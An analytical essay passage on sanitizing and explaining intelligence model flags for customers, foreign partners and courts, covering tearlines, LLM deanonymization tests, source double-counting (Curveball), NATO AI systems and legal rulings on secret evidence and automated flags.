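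An agency has to run all this on its own machines, because sending an uncleared report to an outside company for redaction would disclose what it wants to protect. Doing so is now practical. GLM 5.2, whose weights are public, was competitive with the two commercial models in the test by Vasan and colleagues. For a narrower task, Larooij and Graus (2026) ran a small model on consumer hardware in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* to find sentences that officials may withhold because they reveal internal deliberations. With worked examples and step-by-step prompts, the model caught more of these sentences than earlier systems.

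### Attacking the draft

The best test of a sanitized text is to have someone try to undo the sanitization. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026), ordinary language models with web search linked 6 of 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to specific published works. Nobody knew who the other scientists were, so the success rate was hard to measure.

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For most of the stronger models, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models had identified. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of that sample.

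Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. An agency can't substitute false details in a tearline, because ICD 209 requires the facts to match the original.

These results overstate the danger to some sources, because everyone in the test had a public web page and an informant at site A probably doesn't. But they understate what the plant's owner could do, because he has his gate register and a list of everyone who knew about the January deliveries, which search engines can't find.

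To test the tearline on site A, the analyst can give it to a language model along with the facts the owner would know, and ask how the agency found out. She should also run the test without the tearline, because the model might guess phones anyway. If it names phones in 4 of 20 runs without the tearline and 5 of 20 with it, the tearline gives away very little. If it names phones in 15 of 20 runs with the tearline, she has to rewrite the tearline. Even if the model never guesses correctly in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14%, so one clean batch doesn't prove the tearline is safe. The model must search a stored copy of public pages during the test, because queries to the live web would reveal the draft to outsiders.

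The test result also depends on how strong the attacker is. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a model trying to fill in a document's redactions scored less than 0.1 out of 1 for accuracy, but that model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, working only from the surrounding text. Even when the average score is low, the attacker may have recovered the one word that matters. Bodea (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, suggests using the attack defensively by having a model reconstruct sanitized text as a final processing step, which can improve both the text's quality and its privacy.

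The tearline must also work for honest readers. The analyst can show it to a few people with the export office's level of access and ask whether they would block the shipment, how sure they are and what would change their minds. If they say the decision depends entirely on the trucks, the draft has failed, even if it leaks very little.

### A release checklist

1. Write down the decision the reader has to make, and cut anything that doesn't help with it.
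2. Put the tearline next to the original and compare the facts, likelihood and confidence.
3. Rerun the model without each released reason. If the score barely moves, don't present that reason as the main one.
4. If the released reasons account for less than half of the rise from the baseline, say that most of the weight lies elsewhere.
5. Quote the record of checked flags for the current version of the model, and correct it for how the agency chose which flags to check.
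6. Label any open evidence found after the flag as separate from the model.
7. Get consent from everyone whose information is still in the text.
8. Read the tearline alongside earlier reports that the same people have received, including reports on similar sites.
9. Remove comments, tracked changes, file properties and any sentence about the editing.
10. Run the attack with and without the tearline, and have someone with access to the phone compartment read the guesses.
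11. File the tearline with the original, as ICD 206 requires, keep a list of recipients, and name the person who will tell them if the assessment changes.

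## Explaining a flag to a foreign partner

If the export office acts too late and the machine tools are shipped to site A, customs officers in a friendly country could still hold them when they are moved to another ship there. The analyst can probably send that country the unclassified tearline as it stands. But its government would be stopping another country's cargo, so it wants more evidence than the tearline's mention of trucks. It asks about the heat readings, which are Secret, and about the "evidence that this version does not describe". That evidence includes the purchase records, which came from a different foreign service.

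### What officials may show another government

ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, a 2013 directive known as ICD 403, sets out the American rules. It distinguishes disclosure, in which a foreign official sees the intelligence but keeps no copy, from release, in which the official keeps one. The difference matters for explanations because an official who reads a page for ten minutes will remember which input mattered most, but probably not each input's share, which could later be compared with other reports.

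American policy is to share intelligence with foreign governments when this is lawful, clearly in the national interest and for a specific purpose. Before sharing it, officials must normally expect the recipient to protect it. The deadlines and the rules on refusals are much like those for tearlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015) describes the policy directive. The organization also lists a separate 2014 document on emergencies as related guidance, but a ship already at sea may or may not count as an emergency.

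Only government officials may decide what to disclose or release, so a language model can draft the customs service's version, but an official must judge it safe before it is sent. This probably rules out a system that answers a partner's questions live, unless an official has already approved everything the system can draw on.

ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* lists the disclosures that generally need the Director's own approval. They include anything that would reveal sensitive collection activities "either directly or by inference" and endanger them, so an official has to read the explanation much as the owner of site A would. They also include intelligence about the recipient's own territory. If site A were in the partner's country, the government there would learn even from the sentence about heat that the Americans were watching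 its factories.

### One supplier's veto

The purchase records are harder to share because the agency doesn't own them. The criteria prohibit passing on another government's intelligence without its consent, and the Director can't approve an exception. If the government that supplied the records doesn't reply, the agency can't share them.

Originator control gives American agencies similar power over how other agencies share their information. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, an analytic product that uses originator-controlled information "in whole or in part" may go only to that information's original recipients, unless the originator agrees to more. The Director can overrule an American agency that refuses, but not a foreign government.

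The same guidance requires recipients to get permission before taking investigative, operational or legal action based on such information. An American office that wants to block a shipment therefore needs to know whether its decision rests on the purchase records, which a score alone doesn't show.

The words "in part" cause problems when the product is a model's output. The purchase records contribute 1.1 of the 6.3 that separates site A from the baseline, or 17%. Read literally, the rule lets the supplier block the 91% and every explanation that adds up to it. If the supplier also provided records on the past cases, its data would have influenced every weight, and therefore the model's flags at sites on which it sent no data. The guidance doesn't address weights. ICD 505's highest-marking rule points toward the broad reading of "in part", because it can put the supplier's restrictions on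 every output.

The chance of a refusal rises quickly with the number of suppliers who must consent. If each supplier independently agrees to nine requests in ten, an explanation that needs one supplier's consent can be shared 90% of the time. That falls to 59% with five suppliers and 35% with ten.

If the supplier refuses in the case of site A, deleting the line about purchases isn't enough, because the 91% score still depends on them. Setting their share to zero lowers the score to 77%, but the supplier's data may still have shaped the other weights. The cleanest solution is to train a second model without the records and explain that model's result, whatever it is. The agency would have to label this result as a separate judgment based on part of the evidence, since it no longer matches the original report. It should also avoid giving any reader both scores, because the reader could use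 them to work out how strong the missing evidence is, as with sites A and B.

It is much easier to ask a foreign supplier for permission early. The guidance on originator control lets an originator approve recipients or uses in advance, and an agency could seek similar terms from the supplier on the day the records arrive. It would ask whether it may train a model on the records or use them to score sites, and what it may tell other countries. The supplier might let the agency tell a list of named governments that "Commercial records support this judgment." If the supplier objects to training, the agency can leave its records out at the start instead of rebuilding the model later.

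### Counting one source twice

The customs service's government has its own intelligence service, which has also flagged site A. Whether this corroborates the first flag, as the analyst would naturally assume, depends on where the second flag came from.

Suppose the model's baseline probability that a factory makes missile parts is 2%. Two services each report that it does, and either report alone should multiply the odds by 10, raising the probability to about 17%. If the reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 100 and raise the probability to about 67%. If both rest on the same informant, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at about 17%. Counting that informant twice would change the assessment from "very unlikely" to "likely" on ODNI's scale.

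Sanitization makes it easy to mistake one source for two. One service's report cites "a source with direct access" and the other's cites "reliable human reporting". Both descriptions are true, but each service has removed the dates, job title and phrasing that might have let a reader recognize the same man. An agency's own evidence can also come back to it. The agency sends a partner a sanitized report on site A, the partner feeds it to its own model, the model flags the site, and the partner sends the flag back as its own finding.

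A reader who only suspects that two reports share a source should still discount the second report more than she might expect. The factor of 10 comes from the table's assumption that a source reports 50% of real missile plants and wrongly reports 5% of ordinary factories.

| Chance, before any report, that the services share a source | Factor for two agreeing reports | Probability, starting from 2% |
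|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 65% |
| 1% | 85 | 61% |
| 10% | 38 | 41% |
| 50% | 14 | 21% |
| 100% | 10 | 15% |

A 10% chance that the two services share a source removes more than half of the factor. Two independent sources will both be wrong about an ordinary factory once in 400 times, but a shared source will be wrong once in 20, which makes both reports wrong. So when two services agree on a false report, a shared source is often the reason.

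### Curveball

The best-known failure of this kind did not involve a model. In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, was telling German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed accounts of their interviews to the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency, which had circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims by September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying that he would refuse to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

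The office that received Curveball's reports saw its job as passing them on and did not try to vet him. CIA analysts could check only whether his story was technically plausible and fitted what else they knew. In October 2002 the American agencies stated with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, and they cited multiple sources for the claim that it had mobile plants. Curveball had provided about 100 reports on the plants, and the other sources one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of those other sources a fabricator that May but had never recalled his report.

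Agreement among allies didn't help either, because they were all judging the same man's story. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 noted that the foreign services at a meeting the year before had all judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. A CIA division chief said a German representative had warned him over lunch that autumn that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny saying so. In December the Germans again refused access, but they allowed the United States to use the claims in public if it protected the source. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. Inspectors found no mobile weapons plants after the invasion, and the CIA withdrew the reporting as fabricated in May 2004.

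The restricted access made Curveball hard to check, but it doesn't excuse analysts for setting aside evidence that contradicted him. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites.

Readers of the estimate needed to know that the case for the mobile plants rested almost entirely on one man, and that the Americans had no direct access to him. A source descriptor could have included both facts without identifying him. A model could easily have obscured them too. If its input had been the number of reports about mobile plants, it would have counted one engineer's reports as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

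### A statement of independence

Services could reduce double counting by telling each other whether their reports share sources. For site A, the analyst might write, "This judgment and your report of March 4 share no source except commercial images." The partner then knows which part of the agreement between the two reports to discount, and the analyst has named no informant, sensor or supplier.

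Somebody has to compare the two services' sources first. The services could give both lists to a small joint team that reports only the answer, but that team would see every source on both lists. They could instead use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties count the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. This works for phone numbers and invoices, which look the same in both files, but not for an informant who has one code number in Washington and another abroad, or for two summaries of the same conversation. The foreign service could also abuse the method by adding its own president's phone number to its list to find out whether the Americans are monitoring that number.

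The figures for the 2% factory show roughly how much the statement adds. With a 10% chance of a shared source and no statement, two agreeing reports multiply the odds by 38. If a perfect check finds no overlap, that factor rises to 100. If the check misses one shared source in ten, the factor after a clean result is 84, and if it misses half, the factor is 53. The services should therefore measure the miss rate before they rely on the statement, for example by mixing in pairs of old reports known to share a source.

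The statement causes a worse problem when the sources overlap. Suppose the partner has an informant in site A's purchasing office, and the agency replies, "Our reports share a human source." The partner now knows that its informant also talks to the Americans, or that they have another way to get what he says. The agency would prefer to answer "not determined", but if it confirms independence whenever the sources don't overlap, the partner will soon infer that "not determined" means they do.

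To prevent that, the agency has to withhold some harmless answers too. Suppose 10 of every 100 pairs of agreeing reports share a source. The agency answers "not determined" for those 10 and for 18 of the other 90, chosen at random. A partner who gets that answer can infer only a 36% chance that the pair shares a source. But the 18 independent pairs lose most of their value as corroboration, because a careful reader will count an undetermined pair as little more than one report. The remedy therefore works well when there is nothing to hide, but it only partly conceals a shared source. It is still better than letting readers assume that reports from two services come from two sources.

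### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Thin explanations can also make readers doubt something true. On February 3, 2022, the United States accused Russia of planning to stage a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. According to Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022), officials had declassified the information hoping that publishing it would deter the plan. The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Press Briefing* (2022) records the specific claim that one option was a propaganda video with fake explosions and corpses.

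The journalist Matt Lee asked the department's spokesman, Ned Price, for evidence. The Washington Examiner reports that Price cited the need to protect sensitive sources and methods, and answered further doubts by appealing to the credibility of the American and British governments. Reporters were still asking about the exchange the next day, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022).

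Allied governments got private briefings as well, and some remained unconvinced that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would cost Russia far too much and that Russia had other options.

That dispute was mainly about Putin's intentions rather than sources. Everyone could see the Russian troops, but as RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* puts it, whether they were there for diplomatic pressure or a full-scale invasion was "open to interpretation". More detail about American collection might have persuaded the French, but they could have accepted every intercept and still thought the consequences of an invasion would deter Putin. An explanation that separated the evidence from the assumptions about his intentions would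 at least have shown where the two sides disagreed.

Russia's invasion three weeks after Price's briefing confirmed the main warning, though not every detail of the alleged video. No public account suggests that the warning depended on a model's output. But readers could examine little of the underlying evidence in either 2003, when many trusted a false conclusion, or 2022, when some doubted a true one. Readers in that position have to judge the sender instead. A partner that receives a model's flag can at least ask for the model's verified track record.

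### What allies share in 2026

Allies have begun to share software as well as reports. In March 2025, NATO signed a contract for a version of the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines military data and runs AI models on it. DefenseScoop reports that NATO's version serves Allied Command Operations, the alliance's operational command. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that American commands around the world already used Maven heavily. A NATO representative told Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, that the system was already active in nine member nations.

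NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on June 22, 2026, and may now run on the alliance's classified network. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that the system can use any AI model, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta. NATO also has narrower shared tools, such as MAINSAIL, which helps operators spot unusual activity that might threaten seabed security. NATO Allied Command Transformation says two commands have run MAINSAIL around the clock since December 2024.

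It is much less clear what an officer learns about why these systems raised a flag. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) denies that NATO's Maven is a "black box", but it is describing a tool for designing exercises. NATO doesn't appear to have published any rule that entitles a member state to an explanation.

The American rules don't guarantee a foreign partner an explanation either. ODNI tells its chief AI officer to help share AI with foreign partners where appropriate. But the notice that AI was involved doesn't have to give reasons, and ICD 505 lets only the American agencies' own staff challenge a model's findings. A partner that wants the same right has to negotiate for it.

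Shared systems also create new ways to count evidence twice. Eighteen allies committed to a pooled satellite program that combines national and commercial sources, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*. In November 2026, NATO and the US Space Force announced a marketplace to speed up purchases of commercial space data (NATO, 2026). Two members might flag the same factory after running the same model on the same picture, and each could sincerely report the result as its own judgment. Even if both use Maven, they may not have done this, because the platform can run different models on different data.

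A statement of independence should therefore cover the model and its version as well as the sources. This part is usually easier to release, because the name of a commercial model or image supplier is rarely as sensitive as an informant's identity. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues on strategic grounds that European allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. Separately built European models would also give the alliance a better second check on sites like A, as long as their builders didn't train them on the same past cases.

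## Explaining a flag to a court

If customs officers in the friendly country hold the machine tools, the company that owns them can sue. A court differs from the other audiences because the company can challenge the explanation of the flag and the judge can order the government to say more, while a customer who dislikes a tearline can only ask for a better one.

Courts differ in what they let a government substitute for a secret, who may see the secret, and which side loses if no substitute is good enough. Most of the rules developed from cases about informants, intercepts and documents. A model is harder to summarize than these, because the person it flagged may need to dispute both the facts it used and how it weighted them.

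### Summaries in American criminal trials

Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. A defendant who wants to use classified information must give notice, and the judge decides before trial whether the information is relevant and admissible. If it is, the government can offer a summary instead, or a statement admitting the facts that the information would tend to prove. The judge must accept either substitute if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

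If the substitute fails that test and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge normally dismisses the charges. The judge can instead choose a milder penalty, such as dropping some of the counts, barring a witness or deciding the disputed point against the government.

Suppose American prosecutors charge Marek Dolan, a fictional freight broker, with arranging the illegal shipment to site A. A model had flagged him as a likely courier for the missile program. His lawyers learn that the model gave another broker a higher score for the same shipment. The government could admit that "an official analysis identified another person as more likely to be the courier", which would give the defense nearly everything it needs from the secret file.

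A summary works much less well if the defense says the model misled the investigators. Even if the jury knows that one flag in five is wrong, an expert would need to change the inputs and run the model again to find out whether this flag counted the same evidence twice. The judge could let an expert with a clearance do this in a secure room and then approve a summary of the results. Defense lawyers with clearances already read classified files that their clients may not see.

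Dolan may never get that far. The act also lets a judge who has heard only the government's side approve deletions and summaries in the files that prosecutors hand over before trial. A judge who doesn't know what the defense will argue can easily miss why a model matters to the defense.

The government also can't show the jury a fuller explanation than the defendant gets. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), a federal appeals court found that prosecutors had violated the defendant's right to confront the evidence by giving jurors complete copies of classified documents when he had received only redacted ones. The court still upheld his conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

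### Giving up a prosecution to protect a technique

In *United States v. Michaud*, the government dropped its case to keep a technique secret. In early 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, and ran it for about two weeks. The Tor network hid visitors' internet addresses, so the FBI obtained a warrant to send their computers code that would reveal the addresses. Prosecutors then charged Jay Michaud.

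His lawyers asked for all of the code, including the exploit, the part that broke through the browser's security. They wanted to check whether it had done more than the warrant allowed, and whether it had left the computer open to someone else who could have put files there. The government offered the part that collected the data but refused to hand over the exploit. In May 2016 the judge accepted that the defense needed the exploit and that the government had good reason to withhold it. He excluded the evidence the technique had produced. Prosecutors appealed, but in March 2017 they asked to dismiss the charges because disclosure was "not currently an option".

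Several other judges in Playpen cases decided that the defense didn't need the exploit, and those prosecutions went ahead. So a government can't reliably predict whether a technique will stay secret in court. The FBI's code had also produced the evidence itself, so prosecutors had difficulty arguing that the code was irrelevant. A model's flag, by contrast, usually only gives investigators a place to look. If they then find a forged export license in Dolan's office, prosecutors will argue that the license proves the case and the model is irrelevant.

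### Hiding where a case began

That argument tempts investigators to use parallel construction. They leave out the flag and present a second route to the evidence as the origin of the case. Reuters reported in 2013 that a Drug Enforcement Administration unit passed on tips from intercepts and informants and told agents to conceal its role, even from prosecutors and judges. An agent might learn where a certain truck would be. Local police would then find a reason to stop it, and the report would describe an ordinary traffic stop.

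Investigators have concealed their use of phone patterns in the same way. Under a program called Hemisphere, AT&T searched its call records on behalf of American drug investigators. When a suspect threw away a phone, AT&T's software could look for a new phone with a similar calling pattern. Official slides included instructions for investigators to keep Hemisphere out of their documents and to obtain the relevant records again with an ordinary subpoena.

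Evidence can have a legitimate second source. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed evidence that police had first seen during an illegal entry, provided that a later search under a warrant was genuinely independent of that entry. Among other requirements, what the police saw during the entry could not have prompted them to seek the warrant. If a model's flag sent the police to Dolan's office, a subpoena issued the next day isn't independent of the flag. The flag may have been legal, but a judge can't decide whether it was unless someone tells her about it.

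Parallel construction also hides the model's errors from the courts. Suppose police stop 100 trucks because of flags and find contraband in 20. The courts see only 20 successful traffic stops. Prosecutors could avoid both problems by telling the judge about the flag in private and letting her decide what the defense needs to know.

### Whether a jury could hear the flag itself

Prosecutors could also offer the flag as evidence. Under the federal rules, an expert who relies on a model must show that its methods are reliable. The rules are weaker for other witnesses. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

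Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was meant to close this gap by applying the expert standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the judiciary's advisory committee voted 8-1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Most commenters on the term "machine-generated" thought it too broad, and some saw no need for a rule yet. The committee redrafted the proposal in May 2026 but did not send it forward, according to its chair's report (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

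The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying draft note says a judge should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain it. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the model was trained and producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The judge would also consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access to the system.

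Site A's model would do well on the first point because anyone can follow its addition, but it would do badly on access. Its record of 120 confirmed flags out of 150 would help only if the judge considered an error rate of one in five low. The rule also wouldn't apply to most intelligence flags, since the rules of evidence largely don't apply when police seek a search warrant.

As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft. In September, the only evidence rule before the Judicial Conference (2026) for final approval concerned the use of old convictions to discredit witnesses. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

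### When secrecy ends a civil case

A prosecutor who won't disclose a secret may lose the case. In a civil suit against the government, the plaintiff is more likely to be the one who loses, because the government can withhold the secret under the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security.

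If the privilege claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence. The suit can continue without it, but the judge will dismiss the suit if the plaintiff can no longer prove their case, if the government can no longer present a valid defense, or if a trial would risk revealing the secret. Dolan could therefore sue over an incorrect flag and lose without learning what it was based on.

The Supreme Court established the modern test for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures, and critics found nothing in it that looked like a military secret.

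Rahinah Ibrahim's case is closer to that of someone flagged by a model. Police stopped her, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in January 2005 because she was on the No Fly List. She sued. The government invoked the state secrets privilege and tried to have the case dismissed, but the judge let it go to trial. An FBI agent had misread a form and checked the wrong boxes. He learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath, almost nine years after he made it.

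A wrong weight or a mistyped phone number in a model could be just as hard to notice from outside. Ibrahim's lawyers found the error because they could question the person who made it, and he remembered what he had meant to do. With a model, they would have needed the input file and somebody who could check it.

Since a 2014 ruling, the US government has told citizens and permanent residents who challenge a ban on flying whether they are on the No Fly List. Where possible, it also gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons. A federal appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019. European courts have gone further in some cases by requiring such a summary for a fair hearing.

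### Gists and special advocates

In a closed procedure, the judge sees secret evidence that one party doesn't. British law gives that party a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who reads the evidence and argues on his behalf. She can talk to him freely before she reads it. Afterwards she generally needs permission to discuss the case with him, although he can still send her information.

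In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreigners whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists, the European Court of Human Rights held that a hearing that uses secret evidence can be fair if the open allegations are specific enough for the person to answer. If the government says that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can give the special advocate an alibi or another reason for being there, even if he never sees the evidence. But the hearing isn't fair if the open case consists only of general assertions and the secret evidence is decisive.

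The Court found a violation for four of the men. Two of them had seen open evidence about money they had allegedly raised for terrorism, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret. A model's flag can easily create the same problem, because Dolan may know which trips he took but not why they looked suspicious.

Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied this ruling to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. It held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to instruct his lawyers effectively. The Home Secretary revoked the orders on two of the three men rather than disclose more. But the right to a gist isn't universal. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance wasn't entitled to one in his discrimination claim.

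The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) adopted a similar rule for border decisions in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian citizenship and kept most of its reasons secret. The CJEU held that he must at least learn the essence of the grounds for the refusal, though the state may withhold evidence if revealing it would endanger people or expose its methods. Grounds and evidence are fairly easy to separate when the evidence comes from a person. For example, a man's attendance at a camp is a ground for refusing him entry, and the account of an informant who saw him there is evidence. When a model flags someone because of a pattern in his phone use, that pattern may be both the ground and the evidence.

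### The passenger-data ruling

The CJEU dealt directly with automated flags in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data on every passenger entering or leaving the Union to a national passenger unit. Software compares the data with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to identify people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime, including people nobody had suspected before. An official must review each hit before the unit passes it on for action. A Belgian human rights group argued that the whole system was unlawful.

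The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It said that automated processing necessarily has "a fairly substantial margin of error", since it uses unverified data and fixed criteria. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six hits. The Court therefore required officials to use objective criteria when reviewing hits, record their reviews and give their own conclusion priority over the software's.

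The Court also held that "pre-determined" criteria rule out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights "without human intervention or review". *A Directive altered beyond recognition* recounts the Court's second objection, that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a hit, which could deprive the person of an effective remedy in court.

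The table shows which of these objections apply to each of four versions of a passenger model. The last column is an interpretation, since the Court didn't rule on particular designs.

| Model | Changes itself without review | Reasons for a hit can be traced | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a few inputs, with fixed weights | No | Yes | Probably allowed |
| Adds a few inputs, retrains itself every night | Yes | Yes | Banned |
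| Large neural network, with fixed weights | No | Only approximately | Open to challenge |
| Large neural network, retrains itself every night | Yes | Only approximately | Banned |

Lawyers disagree about the third row. Kuşkonmaz, in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, reads the ruling as a de facto ban on machine learning, while Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the ban debatable. On the narrow reading, a person could approve a trained network before use, and its criteria would then be fixed. But nobody can meaningfully review ten million weights one by one, so this reading is more convincing for a model like site A's, whose weights fit on a card. The objection about an effective remedy still applies to a large network, even one that is never retrained.

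The ruling also specifies who may see what. During the administrative procedure, the authorities needn't reveal the criteria or the program, but they must let the person understand how these work well enough to decide whether to go to court and argue, for example, that the criteria discriminate. Once the case is in court, both the judge and the person must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The state may withhold material from the person if disclosure would threaten state security, but it must still give the judge all of it.

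An agency that wants to use such a model therefore has to be able to explain it to a judge, even if it can't explain it to anyone else. It should keep the exact version that produced the flag, the inputs as they were that day and the reviewer's notes. If the agency retrains the model in June and deletes the old weights, it can't show a judge in September how the model produced a flag in April. A contract that lets the supplier keep its model secret from the agency would cause the same problem.

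The Court also required criteria that take account of evidence in a person's favor. Site A's model has no input for such evidence. Its four measurements can only raise an unusual site's score, and a record of cement deliveries would not change that score. A passenger model built the same way would be easy to challenge on this ground.

The ruling concerns airline bookings, but the CJEU had set related limits on phone data in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It required a court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, to review any decision authorizing automated analysis, and it said the models should be "specific and reliable". EU law, and therefore both rulings, may not apply if an intelligence agency collects phone data with its own equipment, without ordering companies to process it. The person would then have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights,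 including the rules on gists.

### A credit score as a comparison

Companies also want to keep some models secret. In the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. She asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given her meaningful information or a sufficient reason for withholding it.

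The CJEU held that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The phrase "actually applied" comes close to legally requiring a faithful explanation. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, since most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

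If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an answer in that case. National law can't decide in advance that trade secrets always come first. As with passenger data, the person gets an explanation they can understand, and the judge can see the secret.

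But a lender can provide the remedy more easily than an intelligence agency can. The lender's secret is usually its formula, and the customer already knows her own income and address, so telling her "You would have passed with €200 more a month" does the company little harm. An agency often needs to keep the input itself secret. A courier who is told "You would not have been flagged if your phone had been on" learns to leave it on next time.

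### Drafting a gist for Dolan

Suppose Dolan is a citizen of one EU country and another refuses him entry as a suspected courier. The model behind the refusal used data on his travel and his phone. It only adds up its inputs and flags anyone who scores above 60%.

| Input | Log-odds | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, about 1 traveler in 400 | -6.0 | |
| Three trips to a port, each within two days of a suspicious shipment | +2.5 | 17% |
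| Phone off for most of each trip | +1.6 | 33% |
| Indirect phone contact with a suspected buyer | +2.8 | 13% |

The total of 0.9 gives a score of 71%. The government's first draft reads, "A statistical model found a 71% probability that your travel and communications are those of a courier." Dolan can't answer this beyond saying that he isn't a courier, because the draft doesn't mention anything he did that he could deny or explain. A score describes how a model treats people with similar data, so it isn't an allegation about his conduct.

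The last column of the table helps with the test from *A and Others*, which asks whether secret evidence is decisive. Without any one of the three inputs, Dolan falls below the threshold, so all three are decisive in that sense. A person who barely crosses a threshold may therefore need a more detailed gist than someone far above it. The second draft covers all three:

> We refused you entry because we suspect you carry payments for people who buy machine tools for a missile program. You visited the port on March 4–6, April 8–10 and May 13–15, and each time a suspicious shipment left within two days of your visit. Your phone was off for most of each trip. You have also been in indirect contact with a person suspected of buying for the program. A statistical model combined these facts, and an official reviewed the result.

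Dolan can respond to this. He says he went to a monthly auction of used machine tools, which bans phones in the hall, and that buyers ship their purchases right afterwards, which is why the shipments left at about the same time. He has invoices and a ticket for each date. If the judge accepts that honest brokers at the auction behave this way as often as couriers do, the trips and the phone no longer count against him. That leaves the baseline and the contact, which together give 4%.

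The model would still give 71% if someone ran it again, because its inputs haven't changed and none of them measures auctions. The judge therefore has to treat the score as one piece of evidence that Dolan's answer can weaken, and an official who only reruns the model hasn't considered that answer.

Dolan can't do much about the indirect contact because he doesn't know whose number connects him to the buyer. The special advocate can look it up in the secret file. If it belongs to the auction house's switchboard, half the brokers in the region share that contact, and all three signs come from the same innocent habit. She would recognize this only because Dolan told her about the auction, which he mentioned only because the gist gave him the dates. With the first draft, she might have seen the number and noticed nothing odd.

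She can also challenge parts of the model that Dolan knows nothing about. The baseline may come from a training file that engineers deliberately filled with known couriers. If only one real traveler in 4,000 is a courier, instead of one in 400, Dolan's original score falls from 71% to about 20%. She can ask how many of the model's flags proved correct in a random sample, whether "off" includes a phone that merely lost its signal, and whether any input could have counted in his favor. To do this well, she needs a security-cleared technical expert. British special advocates have long complained that in practice they can't call their own evidence, which would be a serious handicap here.

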